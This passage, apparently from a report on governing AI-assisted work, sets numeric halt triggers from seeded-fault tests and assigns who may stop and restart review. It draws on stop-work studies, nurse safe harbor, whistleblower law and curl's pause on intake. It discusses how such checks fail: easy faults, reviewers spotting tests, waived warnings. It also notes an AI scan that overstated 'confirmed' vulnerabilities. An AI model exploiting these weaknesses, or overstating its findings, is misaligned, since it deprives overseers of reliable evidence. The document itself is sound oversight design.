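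| Halt if reviewers catch at most | False halts a year at a true rate of 80% | Chance of a halt each week at 70% | Chance of a halt each week at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 of 40 | 0.4 | 19% | 68% |
| 27 of 40 | 2.2 | 42% | 87% |
| 29 of 40 | 8.4 | 69% | 96% |

Suppose a false halt delays work by 50 hours. Halting at 29 instead of 27 adds about six false halts a year, or roughly 300 hours of delay. If the catch rate falls to 70% once a year, halting at 29 ends that episode nearly a week sooner, which prevents about one escaped fault. The higher number is therefore worth using only if an escaped fault does at least as much harm as about 280 hours of delay. A typical bug does far less harm than that, but a leak of customer records could do far more, so a team that handles such records might reasonably choose 29.

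After five false halts in a year, people will assume that the sixth is false too, and this loss of trust is harder to measure in hours. The only way to reduce both false halts and missed failures at once is to collect more evidence, either by planting more faults or by combining several weeks of results.

### Warning levels

A warning level lets the team react to weaker evidence without stopping. Each of the four triggers can have one.

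| Trigger | Warning | Halt |
|---|---|---|
| Load limit | A day's changes need more than the 40 reviewer hours available | The shortfall remains at the end of the next working day |
| Catch rate | Reviewers catch 28 or 29 of 40 | They catch 27 or fewer, or the running score reaches 6 |
| Reviewer's statement | A reviewer can't follow one change | A reviewer says that she can't check changes of that kind |
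| Missing evidence | The weekly result is late, or records lack the documents reviewed | The evidence is still missing one working day later |

A warning must require the team to act, or people will soon stop reading it. Changes over the load limit wait without approval. A change that a reviewer can't follow also waits while its author explains or rewrites it. After a low test score, the team looks at which faults reviewers missed and uses the formula to decide how many fewer changes to accept the following week. If the true catch rate is 70%, the team can keep to 2.4 escaped faults by accepting no more than 400 changes.

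A team that catches 80% of faults overall would catch 28 or 29 in about 12% of weeks, so it should expect around six false warnings of this kind a year. That is tolerable for a step that reduces volume somewhat for a week. The first halt level for load, unlike the others, gives the team a day to fix the problem. This is safe only because the excess changes stay in the queue that day. If the software let reviewers approve all 180 changes anyway, a day's work would go through unchecked.

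### Fixing the numbers in advance

The team has to choose these numbers before it sees any results, because almost any bad result looks excusable afterward. Ghanem assigns such decisions to an "accountable owner" who is independent of the people who build or run the AI, and wants the decisions recorded.

Suppose reviewers catch 26 of 40 faults, which should halt the process. Somebody then removes two of the missed faults, arguing that they were unfair. The result is now 26 of 38, the upper end of the interval rises to 81%, and work continues. The two faults may have been unfair, but nobody checked whether any of the caught faults were unfair too. If the team wants to exclude bad test items, someone who doesn't know the results should check all 40 before the week begins.

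Allowing retests makes it easier for a team to pass when its review has stopped working. A team whose true catch rate has fallen to 60% has a 13% chance of passing in a given week. If it can take the test up to three times and keep the best result, that chance rises to 34%. The rule should therefore state that the first complete result counts.

The definition of a catch needs the same treatment. A reviewer who rejects a change because of a spelling mistake in a comment hasn't caught the security hole in it, but a lenient manager could count the rejection as a catch. It is better to require the reviewer to name the planted fault, or describe it clearly enough that its author would know what to fix.

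The numbers that trigger a halt should change when the volume, the AI model or the tolerable harm changes, because the required catch rate depends on all three. The new numbers should apply from the following week and never to results already recorded.

### How the triggers fail

Easy faults weaken the test most because they raise every reviewer's score. If 10 of the 40 planted faults are so obvious that nobody misses them, and reviewers catch 60% of the rest, the chance of a halt falls from 87% to 42%. This can happen without any cheating, because obvious faults are quicker to invent. The person who plants the faults should know which ones reviewers always find and stop using them.

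Reviewers can also learn to recognize the test, especially if praise or a bonus depends on the score. If they recognize 20 of the 40 faults as planted and catch 60% of the other 20, they will score 32 on average, exactly the required 80%. Pistillo and colleagues note that such tests probably overstate how much people detect in ordinary work, since reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test. A failing score is therefore strong evidence of a real problem, while a passing score may only show that reviewers were more alert than usual.

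Managers tend to dismiss warnings one at a time. A manager sees a score of 29, correctly reasons that it could be bad luck, and lets work continue as normal. The next week she does the same. At a true rate of 80%, three consecutive scores of 29 or lower would occur by luck about 0.4% of the time, compared with 33% at a true rate of 70%. Each waiver was reasonable on its own, but by judging each score separately, the manager ignored strong evidence. A sensible clause would let her waive one warning, with her name and reason on record, but not the next one.

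The team can check its planted faults against real ones. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that companies record whether they find each defect in AI-generated work during review, between review and release, or after release. Suppose the team's reviewers found 125 serious faults last quarter and another 60 came to light later. The reviewers then caught at most 68% (125 of 185), since other faults may still be undiscovered. If they caught 80% of the planted faults over the same period, those faults were too easy or the reviewers recognized them. The team has to wait for later faults to surface before it can make this comparison, and *Measuring AI R&D Automation* rates the feasibility of keeping such records as low to moderate, partly because people and AI often write the same piece of work together. But the comparison doesn't depend on anyone's skill at inventing faults. When the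 two figures differ this much, the team should rely on the one from real faults and treat the catch rate as having fallen below its halt level.

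## Who may stop the process and who may restart it

After a score of 27 out of 40, a person or a piece of software still has to close the queue to stop the process. The software team could leave that to its reviewers, a named officer outside the product team, an automatic rule, the company's board or an outside body such as a regulator.

| Holder | Speed | Knowledge | Conflict of interest | Exposure to pressure |
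|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every reviewer | Minutes | Knows her own work at first hand, but not the whole team's results | Her own deadlines, and reluctance to admit skimming | High, because her manager rates her |
| Named officer | Hours | Sees every test score and complaint, but can't judge each change | Small, if the officer's pay doesn't depend on output | Moderate, because the company is still the employer |
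| Automatic rule | Seconds after a result arrives | Only what somebody measures | None of its own, but the people who set the numbers may have one | None at the moment of the halt |
| Board | Days or weeks | Mostly what managers report | Responsible for the company's revenue as well as its risks | Low from managers, higher from investors |
| Outside body | Weeks or months | Little about daily work | Little financial stake | Political pressure and lobbying |

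If all ten reviewers can halt the process, each may leave it to the others. An article from IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk, describes a safety manager at a construction company who credited stop-work authority with improving his firm's safety record but couldn't recall anyone ever stopping work. The article attributes such inaction partly to the bystander effect. In one experiment by the psychologists Darley and Latané, 70% of people helped a woman in distress when they were the only witness, but only about 40% did when others were present. Similarly, an overloaded reviewer who sees nine colleagues still approving changes may conclude that she is the only one who can't keep up.

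A named officer can't assume that somebody else will act, but the company can still fire that person. In autumn 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers two days after its president signed a White House accord that included a commitment to work with independent evaluators. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) reports that one of the three had been a contact for such an evaluator. OpenAI says the researchers mishandled sensitive information, which they deny. Koch, who helps AI whistleblowers, sides with the researchers, and outsiders can't easily check either account. Whichever is right, the company alone decided whether they kept their jobs. An officer who can halt a profitable process needs more job security, such as a rule that only the board may dismiss them.

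With an automatic rule, nobody needs the courage to stop the process, because the software that merges approved changes can stop merging them once the score triggers the rule. But reviewers still have to report problems the tests don't measure. The pressure to keep the process running also shifts to the people who enter the results and maintain the software, so nobody on the product team should be able to switch the rule off.

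Boards meet too rarely to stop a process in time. They are better suited to decisions that should be made slowly, such as how many escaped faults the company will tolerate.

An outside body can be slower still, depending on how the law sets it up. *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* describes a leaked draft of a federal bill, which its author, Wiblin, attributes to Anthropic and opposes. To halt the training of a model, the Commerce Secretary would have to personally approve a detailed case and take it to one federal court in Washington. The government would have to show that the risk was imminent and no milder measure would work. The order would lapse after 45 days unless the government proved its case again. California may choose a different approach. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the state published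 recommendations for AI safety legislation that include ways for it to respond to emergencies. Outside bodies are most useful when a company ignores its own stop rule, but they can't watch one software team's queue from day to day.

### Letting many people stop and few restart

The offshore rule lets anyone stop the work but allows only one person to restart it. The same division suits AI review. A reviewer knows that she can't check the changes in front of her, but she doesn't know whether her nine colleagues have the same problem. Whoever restarts the process has to know whether they do.

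A needless halt causes a delay that everyone notices and wants to end, whereas a premature restart lets unchecked work take effect again while everyone believes the problem is fixed.

Letting more people stop the process makes it more likely that somebody will. Suppose the review has failed, and each reviewer with the power to stop the process has a 20% chance of using it in any given week. If only one reviewer has that power, the stop will take five weeks on average. If ten have it, the chance that at least one acts in a given week is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. Even if the presence of colleagues reduced each person's chance of acting as much as in the bystander experiment, from 20% to about 11%, the chance that at least one acts would still be 70%. Both figures assume that the reviewers decide independently, which is optimistic.

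The same arithmetic supports the objection that this split invites needless halts. The more people can halt the process alone, the more it depends on the most nervous of them. If each reviewer halts it by mistake once every two years, ten reviewers cause five needless halts a year, on top of the two or so that chance test scores already cause. At 50 hours of delay each, those five add up to 250 hours a year.

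Reducing the time lost to each mistaken halt is better than taking the power to halt away from most reviewers. A reviewer's halt could cover only the kind of change that she can't check, and the officer could have one working day to look into it. If each mistaken halt then lost 5 hours instead of 50, five in a year would lose 25 hours, half as much as one mistaken halt of the whole process.

If the officer misses the deadline, the halt should continue. Otherwise a manager could end any halt by keeping the officer busy. The 45-day limit in the leaked bill instead requires the people who want the work to stay stopped to keep proving their case.

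An officer with sole power to restart may be too cautious, since people will blame them more for a bad restart than for a long halt. The product manager should therefore be able to appeal to the board while the process stays halted. The officer also needs a named deputy so that a vacation doesn't prolong the halt.

### How workers use the authority

Few studies examine how people use stop-work authority. The three here draw on ten focus groups, ten operators whom a researcher accompanied at work, and six interviews. All three concern industrial or field work, and none measured whether the authority prevents accidents.

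Weber, MacGregor and colleagues (2018), in *We can stop work, but then nothing gets done*, ran focus groups with workers in various roles in the liquefied petroleum gas industry. They concluded that stopping an unsafe task depends on procedures, the people around the worker and technical circumstances, as well as the individual's willingness to stop. Fear of other people's reactions and worries about job security, among other things, affected whether workers spoke up.

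For *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?* (Havinga, Bancroft and Rae, 2021), one researcher spent three months at a water utility, partly riding along with six repair crews. On more than half of the days he observed, the crews stopped at least one job, usually by returning it to the dispatchers for another crew. Operators who worked alone handed over all or part of almost half of their jobs.

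Crews made most of these stops because they needed a bigger team or different tools, or because the job would have outlasted the shift. These reasons had little to do with danger, and the crews didn't think of stopping as a safety decision. Nobody asked them to justify it. Operators also knew of colleagues who had stopped because of fatigue and had not been punished.

Written procedures had much less influence. All but one of the crews said that the checklists they filled in that day contained items that were impossible to do, but they carried on because the next crew would have had the same problem. The researcher saw a checklist requirement stop a job only once, when the work turned out to be inside a rail corridor and needed a rail observer. Stopping helped in that case because the dispatchers could arrange for one.

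*Why Formal Stop Work Schemes Do Not Work* (Greenshields, 2017), a master's thesis based on six interviews with workers from safety-critical industries in Western Canada, found that formal schemes became counterproductive because of the paperwork that followed and the possibility of a reprimand. Workers instead prevented harm by casually warning each other. This works when one person can see that another is standing in the wrong place. It would work less well for a failed review, because a casual warning to a colleague leaves the queue open and the manager uninformed.

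Together, the studies suggest that people use a right to stop when they have somewhere to send the work. An overloaded reviewer could pass it to a colleague with free hours, or leave it until tomorrow if it can wait. A reviewer who can't understand the work needs other options, because a colleague with the same training probably won't understand it either. She could return the change to its author to split up or rewrite, pass it to a specialist, or use the fallback. If none of these is available, she is in the same position as a crew with an impossible checklist item and will probably approve the change.

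Havinga and colleagues go further and doubt that workers need a policy permitting them to stop. That seems too strong for AI review. The water crews handed over single jobs, which is closer to rejecting one code change than to halting a process. They also kept working when a job was urgent and no other crew was free. A team whose reviewers are all overloaded is in that situation every day, so it can't rely on handovers alone.

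A written policy also helps people justify stopping work. In focus groups run by Weber and colleagues, workers could point to the policy as their reason for stopping. It is easier for a reviewer to tell her manager that the rule requires a halt than that she has personally decided the team's work is unsafe.

It is safer to give reviewers a right to stop the process and the officer a duty to stop it. Havinga and colleagues note that many stop-work policies also oblige workers to stop, which lets an employer blame them after an accident. A reviewer who missed a failure because she was overloaded shouldn't also be at fault for not reporting the overload.

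### Protecting a reviewer who says the workload is unsafe

The closest precedent for a refusal based on workload comes from nursing in Texas. Under a procedure called safe harbor, a nurse can object to an assignment that she believes would violate her duty to a patient, and a committee made up mostly of nurses decides whether it would. An assignment includes the amount of work, according to the Texas Board of Nursing's *SHNPR Resource*, so a nurse can object to having too many patients. The law has allowed registered nurses to use safe harbor since 1997, and in 2021 Texas was one of two states with such a procedure.

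The nurse has to request safe harbor before she starts the assignment, or when it changes during her shift. The Texas Board of Nursing's *General Information About Safe Harbor* (2020) explains that she first gives her supervisor a short written notice. If patients need her immediately, she can give the notice aloud and the supervisor writes it down. She completes a full account before leaving work.

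Once a nurse requests a peer review committee determination, her employer may not punish her for making the request, and the nursing board may not discipline her for doing the disputed work while the committee is considering it. The Texas Occupations Code's *Request for Peer Review Committee Determination* (2025) requires only that she make the request in good faith, meaning with a reasonable factual or legal basis. No employment contract can take these rights away, and the employer may not punish a colleague who tells her about them.

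However, safe harbor doesn't normally let a nurse refuse an assignment because of staffing. The Texas Board of Nursing's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that a nurse who considers staffing unsafe would normally accept the assignment while the committee decides. She may refuse if the work would be criminal or unprofessional, or if she lacks the basic skills for it and patients would face an unjustifiable risk. If an AI office copied this rule, reviewers could refuse work they couldn't understand but would have to continue if they just had too much of it.

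Nurses have to carry on because patients can't go without care. Most code changes and loan applications can wait, so an overloaded reviewer should be able to leave the excess in the queue. The Texas compromise makes more sense for urgent work, such as emergency scans. The reviewer could do what she can, and the record would show that she objected and the office accepted the risk.

Protection for an actual refusal is also weaker than protection for a request. Under the Texas Occupations Code's *Protection for Refusal to Engage in Certain Conduct*, an employer who disciplines a nurse for refusing doesn't violate that section if the committee later finds that the work would have broken no rule. A rule for AI review should protect good-faith refusals even when they turn out to be mistaken, because otherwise reviewers will wait until they are certain before refusing.

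Other parts of the procedure need little change. Nobody with authority over personnel decisions about the nurse may sit on the committee, and the manager who gave her the assignment may appear only as a witness. The chief nurse may disagree with the committee's finding but must give reasons in writing. If the supervisor finds more staff, the nurse can still have the committee review what happened. An office that kept such requests on file would notice if it had to borrow an extra reviewer every Friday.

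An employer can also pay another organization to run the committee. A small AI office could do this if all its staff report to the same manager.

### What the law protects

No similar procedure exists for AI companies, and US law protects their staff unevenly when they raise safety concerns. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) explain in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that there is no single federal whistleblower law. Federal protections in the private sector mostly cover specific kinds of wrongdoing and generally don't cover warnings about AI safety. Most state laws protect only people who report violations of the law, though New York's is broader.

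California's SB 53, an AI safety law, protects people who disclose certain dangers, but Sayidali and colleagues say the danger must reach a "catastrophic" threshold of more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. An employee who reported that her team had stopped reading its code changes could rarely show a danger that large. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments also narrowed the group of employees who qualify.

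New York's attorney general has invited people who know of unsafe or illegal conduct at AI companies to report it through a confidential portal. Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG’s Whistleblower Push* adds that the state's RAISE Act will require large developers to report safety incidents promptly from January 1, 2027. These measures may expose problems, but they don't give reviewers the power to stop a process.

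The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill, would cover employees, former employees and contractors. Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* explains that they would need to act in good faith but wouldn't have to prove that anyone had broken a law. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that the bill's sponsor tried to speed it through the Senate in late September 2026, but that it was still pending in early November. Senators had also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill. Defense Daily's *Kaine* reported in mid-November that Congress had not yet settled that bill.

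These laws and proposals protect people who disclose information, but none expressly protects an employee who halts a process. The federal bill would cover internal reports, so a reviewer who closed the queue and told her manager why might be protected for the explanation. Her employer could still claim to have fired her for closing the queue. The general right to refuse dangerous work won't help her either, because she isn't the one in danger.

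For now, protection for people who halt a process has to come mainly from the company's own rules and contracts. A promise of no reprisal is weak protection by itself because retaliation is hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues describe an OpenAI safety executive who lost her job within weeks of objecting to a product launch. The company gave an unrelated reason, which she denies. A company could require its board to approve any dismissal or pay cut for a reviewer within a year after she halts a process. This wouldn't stop every reprisal, but her manager would have to justify the decision to people who hadn't missed a deadline because of the halt.

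### Dividing the powers

The power to restart and the power to change the threshold should belong to different people. If the officer held both, a manager who couldn't get a restart could press the officer to lower the threshold instead. The board should therefore decide how many escaped faults the company tolerates, such as the 2.4 a week in the earlier example. The officer can then recalculate the required catch rate whenever the volume changes, without asking the board.

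Nobody should be able to waive a halt. If work can't wait, it should go through the fallback, because a waiver would let it through with no working review.

| Power | Who holds it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Warn | Any reviewer, and the automatic rule | A mistaken warning costs little |
| Halt one kind of change | Any reviewer | She is the first to know that she can't check it, and the narrow scope limits the delay |
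| Halt the whole process | The automatic rule; the officer must do it if the software fails or the rule misses a failed review | Nobody has to argue with a manager about a stated trigger, and one person is responsible for everything else |
| Waive a warning | The product manager, once and in writing | One poor result may be bad luck, and she knows what a delay would cost |
| Waive a halt | Nobody | Urgent work has the fallback |
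| Restart | The officer, after hearing from whoever called the halt; the product manager may appeal to the board | The officer sees the whole team's results and has no delivery deadline |
| Change the threshold | The officer may make it stricter; only the board may tolerate more escaped faults | Accepting more harm should be slow, and somebody outside the product team should have to defend it |

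## Drafting the stop clause and following it from halt to restart

The software team has its numbers and knows who holds which power, but it still needs a clause that people can follow when a release is due. The clause below is an example for that team. Another office could keep the ten parts but would have to change most of their contents.

> **Illustrative stop clause**
>
> 1. **Scope.** This clause covers every change to the product's code.
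> 2. **Triggers.** The process halts if a shortage of reviewer hours lasts past the next working day, if reviewers catch 27 or fewer of 40 seeded faults, if the running score reaches 6, or if test results or review records are a working day late.
> 3. **Holders.** Software applies the triggers. If it fails, or misses a failed review, the review officer must halt the process. Any reviewer may halt a kind of change that she can't check. The product manager may waive one warning in writing. Nobody may waive a halt or punish anyone for halting in good faith.
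> 4. **What stops.** No change takes effect, even if a reviewer has approved it. The officer may also stop the AI tool or refuse new requests.
> 5. **Safe state.** The live version keeps running unless the officer orders a return to an earlier one.
> 6. **Fallback.** Up to ten urgent changes a day may take effect if two engineers who did not write them review each one in full.
> 7. **Backlog.** Before restart, reviewers recheck every change approved since the last week without a warning, riskiest first.
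> 8. **Restart.** The officer may restart the process when the cause is gone, the expected load fits the reviewer hours, and reviewers catch at least 32 of 40 new seeded faults. The product manager may appeal to the board, but the halt continues during the appeal.
> 9. **Record.** Before work resumes, the officer writes down the trigger, the evidence and the reasons for restarting.
> 10. **Drill.** The officer runs an unannounced practice halt twice a year.

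The clause covers every change because nobody can reliably tell which ones AI helped to write, and asking doesn't work for long. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) describes how the maintainers of curl, a free program for transferring data over networks, added a compulsory question about AI use to their form for reporting security flaws. After a handful of honest answers, reporters stopped admitting that they had used AI. If the clause covered only AI-written changes, contributors would have a reason to claim that they had written everything themselves.

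The triggers are numbers so that nobody has to argue about what "adequate review" means while a deadline approaches. A reviewer's statement that she can't check something is listed under the holders instead, because it stops only one kind of change. The clause names roles, so the team should keep a list beside it of the people who fill them and their deputies.

The officer has to choose the safe state because the live version may already contain badly reviewed changes. Going back to an earlier version removes those changes, but also any security fixes made since, and the older code may not be able to read data the newer code saved.

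The team records why it is restarting before it restarts. The offshore rule allows the record to be made afterward, as soon as practicable, which suits a rig where a short job is waiting. A software team that has been halted for days can spare the hour it takes to write the record first.

### Stopping intake, generation or release

An AI-supported process can stop at three points: intake, when it takes in requests; generation, when the AI produces output; and release, when approved output takes effect.

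When review has failed, release should stop first, because that alone keeps further unchecked work from reaching anyone. If the team only switched off its AI tool, the changes already in the queue would still go through the failed review.

If only release stops, however, drafts pile up. If the AI kept writing 180 changes a day during a halt of 14 working days, 2,520 would be waiting at the end. If 110 new changes a day then came in after the restart, the reviewers, who can check 120, could clear only ten old ones a day. Clearing them all would take 252 working days, or about a year, and most would be useless long before that because the code around them would have changed. In a halt of more than a few days, the officer should therefore stop generation too. Generation should stop at once if the AI can do harm before anyone approves its work, for example by sending messages or altering data.

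Stopping intake makes most sense when reviewers still check each item properly but too many items arrive from outside. It does little when reviewers can't understand the work. The people turned away also still have their problems, and the office doesn't find out how serious those are. Loan applicants can try another bank if theirs stops taking applications, but people who need benefits have nowhere else to go when the benefits office closes its application form.

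### How curl's maintainers reduced their intake

curl's maintainers had too much to check, and most of it came from strangers. Daniel Stenberg, who founded the project and leads its development, estimates that curl runs in up to 30 billion installations, so reports of security flaws take priority over almost everything else. The project paid people who found real ones, from $500 for a minor flaw to $10,000 for a critical one. At a conference in early 2026, as Brockmeier reports, Stenberg said that about one report in six used to be real, and that the figure had fallen to one in 20 or 30. The team therefore had to read three to five times as many reports to find each real flaw. Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] December 20, 2025*, counted twelve reports in one week through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, and the team had confirmed none of them.

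The maintainers tried milder measures first. They banned senders, who could open a new account the next day, and shamed people in public, which helped a little. At the end of January 2026 they announced that, starting February 1, they would no longer pay for reports. They could decide this themselves because no company owns curl. This reduced the incentive to send reports, but they kept accepting them and fixing flaws. They also moved reporting from HackerOne to GitHub, a site where developers share code.

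Reports became less frequent, but Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] February 12, 2026*, couldn't yet tell whether that was a temporary effect of changing platforms, and AI-written junk had already reached the new inbox. GitHub lacked features the team needed, so the maintainers went back to HackerOne on March 1, still without paying for reports. From then on, Stenberg found that junk was no longer a problem. The team confirmed 15% to 16% of reports as vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as in 2024, while reports arrived at about twice the 2025 rate.

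Better AI tools probably explain more of the improvement than the end of the payments does. Maintainers of more than twenty other open-source projects told Stenberg that they saw the same trend, and they are unlikely to have all just stopped paying for reports.

Better reports made the overload worse. A reviewer can dismiss a junk report after recognizing it as junk, but a real flaw needs a patch, an investigation of when it entered the code, and a public advisory. Stenberg (2026) writes in *The pressure* that by late May more than one report was arriving each day, four to five times the 2024 rate. He was spending almost all his working days on them, and his wife had raised concerns about his hours for the first time. Twelve confirmed vulnerabilities were awaiting publication. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*, put the number at eighteen. An office that expects a better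 AI to relieve its reviewers should consider that report quality and workload rose together in these months.

The maintainers then closed the intake for a month. In mid-June, Stenberg (2026) announced in *curl summer of bliss* that they would handle no vulnerability reports from July 1 until the morning of August 3. They still accepted ordinary bug reports and proposed code changes. Customers with paid support contracts kept their full service, but anyone else with an emergency would have to wait until August. The team also delayed the next release by two weeks to leave time for whatever had piled up.

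The plan conflicted with a rule of the system of organizations that assign official identifiers to vulnerabilities. curl belongs to that system, which requires a response to some critical vulnerabilities within 72 hours. Stenberg replied that the organization above curl in the system could step in if necessary. No emergency came up. In *What the bliss taught us*, Stenberg (2026) described the July pause as possibly the project's best decision in a long while. The maintainers felt relieved within days, and they used the time to rest and to review changes they had neglected. The queue of ordinary issues grew somewhat and later returned to its usual length.

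They had feared an avalanche of reports in August, but seven arrived in the first week, and one of those described a real flaw of low severity, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] August 8, 2026*. The rate was still low a week later, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] August 14, 2026*. The low rate doesn't mean that reports held back by a closed intake usually disappear. Stenberg belongs to other security teams that took no break, and the reports they received hardly slowed in July.

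The relief was also temporary. In early October, Stenberg announced that the project's next release would fix 22 vulnerabilities, including the first it had rated high severity since 2023. The team moved the release up by a few weeks because of that flaw. If somebody without a support contract had found it on July 1, the report would have waited a month. In August, Stenberg said nobody knew yet whether attackers had gained anything from the pause, though he would be surprised if they had.

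The pause ended on a set date, regardless of the workload. That was reasonable for curl because its reviews still worked and the reviewers needed rest. A set date would be a poor way to end a halt that began because reviewers had stopped finding errors. curl has since divided the load in a more lasting way. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, the team asks people to submit flaws of low or medium severity in public, ideally with a proposed fix, and handles only the serious ones in private.

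### When the work can't wait

curl's users could mostly wait a month. An emergency patient can't, and neither can someone who needs a benefit payment to cover the rent. In such a process a halt can do more harm than a poor review, unless the office has another way to do the urgent part of the work.

Imagine a hospital where AI drafts reports on 200 scans a day and radiologists check them. Sixty of the scans are urgent. Without the drafts, the radiologists can read 80 scans a day. During a halt they read the 60 urgent ones and the 20 most pressing of the rest, and the other 120 wait or go to another hospital. If 100 scans a day were urgent, the fallback would fall short by 20 every day. The hospital would then need a contract with outside readers, and it would need to sign that contract before it began to rely on the AI. The requirement resembles the one for ordinary review:

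urgent items × time per item without the AI ≤ fallback hours.

The time in this formula should come from a practice run, because radiologists who have worked with drafts for a year may manage only 50 scans a day without them, even if they once managed 80.

Some uses of the AI may be safe during the halt. For instance, it could move a scan up the queue if it detects signs of bleeding, as long as it can't move one down. A false alarm then makes the other patients wait a few minutes longer. The radiologist should still read the scan before seeing the AI's opinion.

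A serious objection to such a fallback is that people working alone and in a hurry may make more mistakes than the AI did with a careless reviewer. If so, switching to the fallback would harm patients. The hospital can find out by testing both methods on the same old scans with known diagnoses. If the AI does better, the fallback should include it. The radiologist could record her own reading first and then compare it with the AI's, and a second radiologist could settle any disagreement. That takes longer per scan, so the hospital would need more fallback hours.

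In a benefits office, the safe state can depend on the outcome of the decision. The office could stop AI-supported refusals and cuts from taking effect, keep existing payments going, and make provisional payments to new claimants in urgent need. An eviction is harder to undo than an overpayment, although demanding money back from poor people also does harm. Suppose 300 claims arrive each day and caseworkers can decide 90 without the AI. If the office pays $400 provisionally on each of the other 210, it advances $84,000 a day, of which $8,400 is at risk if one claimant in ten turns out not to be entitled. A senior official can weigh that sum against the harm of leaving people without money and approve it before any halt occurs.

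The definition of "urgent" also has to be written before the halt, and nobody who is behind on deliveries should be the one to apply it. The software team's clause adds a daily limit of ten. It requires two reviewers because the halt has just put the quality of a single review in doubt. If each reviewer catches 60% of faults and their misses are independent, together they catch 84%. The real figure will be lower, since a fault that is hard for one engineer is usually hard for the other.

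An office may discover while drafting the clause that it has no fallback, perhaps because the people who used to do the work have left. This means it depends on a process it can't stop, and it should fix that before taking on more work.

### Three weeks that end in a halt

The software team's ten reviewers can properly check 120 changes a day. The team has added hours for the seeded faults, so the figures below cover only real changes. The last row uses the earlier assumptions that 2% of changes contain a serious fault and that seeded faults are as hard to catch as real ones.

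| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes approved per day | 110 | 150 | 180 |
| Coverage ratio | 1.09 | 0.8 | 0.67 |
| Seeded faults caught | 34 of 40 | 29 of 40 | 24 of 40 |
| Running score | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| Serious faults that escape | About 2 | About 4 | About 7 |

Week 1 is sound. Its reviewers have slightly more time than they need, and no warning appears.

On Monday of week 2, the load jumped to 150 changes a day, and the reviewers kept up by giving each change 16 minutes instead of 20. Under the clause, this shortage should have triggered a warning that evening and, because it continued, a halt on Tuesday evening. Neither happened, because the team had connected its merging software to the test scores but had left the load figures in a spreadsheet that nobody opened. The officer was supposed to step in if the software failed, but she didn't know that it had.

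The test result arrives on Friday. A score of 29 is a warning, and the product manager waives it, writing that one low score may be bad luck and that a release is due in ten days. She is allowed to do this, and her reasoning would be sound if the score were the only evidence. But she didn't have the spreadsheet open, which shows that the reviewers had a fifth less time than they needed. That makes bad luck a much weaker explanation.

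In week 3 the load reaches 180 changes a day and the time per change falls to about 13 minutes. The reviewers catch 24 of the 40 faults. A team with a true catch rate of 80% would score that low in about 0.3% of weeks. Either the score or the running total alone would halt the process, so the software stops merging changes on Friday evening.

### Rechecking 1,650 changes

By then the team has approved 750 changes in week 2 and 900 in week 3. The team reviewed each of them in too little time, and probably about 11 contain a serious fault that is now live. Rechecking all 1,650 at 120 a day takes 13.75 working days, so the team will be busy until Thursday of week 6.

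If the team had halted on Tuesday of week 2, when the clause required it, it would have had 300 changes to recheck, which takes two and a half days. If the product manager had been unable to waive the warning and the team had halted that Friday, it would have had 750 to recheck, which takes a little over six days. Each further day added 180 changes, or another day and a half of rechecking. She waived the warning to protect a release date ten days away, but the release will now be late by more than the waiver could have saved.

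The fallback adds to the delay. Ten urgent changes a day, each with two reviewers, use 20 of the 120 daily reviews, so the recheck takes sixteen and a half days.

The team will want a shortcut, such as rechecking a random sample of 240 changes, which takes two days, and accepting the rest if the sample is clean. But if 11 of the 1,650 changes are faulty, there is an 18% chance that the sample comes back clean, even if the reader never misses a fault. A clean sample of that size is therefore weak evidence that the other 1,410 changes are sound.

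Sorting by risk helps more. If a third of the changes affect payments or customer data, the team can finish those 550 in under five days, and the officer can withdraw the most worrying ones until somebody has read them. An AI reviewer could also help decide what people read first. Stenberg finds that after curl's human reviewers have run out of objections to a complicated change, AI reviewers can often still find an issue or two. But people have to check what the AI flags, and that takes time. When someone scanned curl with Anthropic's Mythos model, the report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, and curl's security team agreed with one of them after hours of work.

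The engineer who first approved a change shouldn't recheck it. For every fault it finds, the team should also note the date the change was approved. If reviewers missed as many faults in the first days of week 2 as in the last days of week 3, the review was probably failing before the load rose, and the team should recheck week 1 too.

The team could also restart at half volume, accepting 60 new changes a day and rechecking 60 old ones. Users would get some improvements sooner, but the recheck would take 27.5 days, and some faulty changes would stay live twice as long. The model clause prohibits this, though a team whose faulty changes only waste time might sensibly allow it.

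### What must be true before a restart

A low test score triggered the halt, but the underlying cause was a 64% rise in volume with no increase in reviewers. A limit of 110 changes a day, which the software enforces on the authors, removes that cause, whereas telling the reviewers to concentrate does not. If the team also changes its AI model, its tests and its reviewers in the same week, it won't know which change made the difference. curl's maintainers had this problem in February, after ending the payments and switching platforms on the same day.

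The load after the restart has to fit the reviewers' hours, so the officer should check what authors plan to submit, since the queue during a halt is a poor guide. At 110 changes a day, the team needs about 37 of its 40 daily hours. If the load grows by 30% a year, it will reach 120 changes a day in four months and take up about all 40 hours. The officer should record that date as the deadline for checking the load again.

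For the seeded test, someone outside the product team uses a separate copy of the code to plant 40 new faults among the changes that reviewers are rechecking, so the test does not need its own batch of changes. The reviewers must catch at least 32 before the process can restart, although catching 28 is enough to keep a running process going. A running process halts only on strong evidence that its review has failed. After a halt, the team already has that evidence and must show that the review works again, so the threshold is higher.

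| True catch rate | Chance of catching 28 or more of 40 | Chance of catching 32 or more of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 13% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 58% | 11% |
| 80% | 96% | 59% |
| 85% | 99% | 86% |

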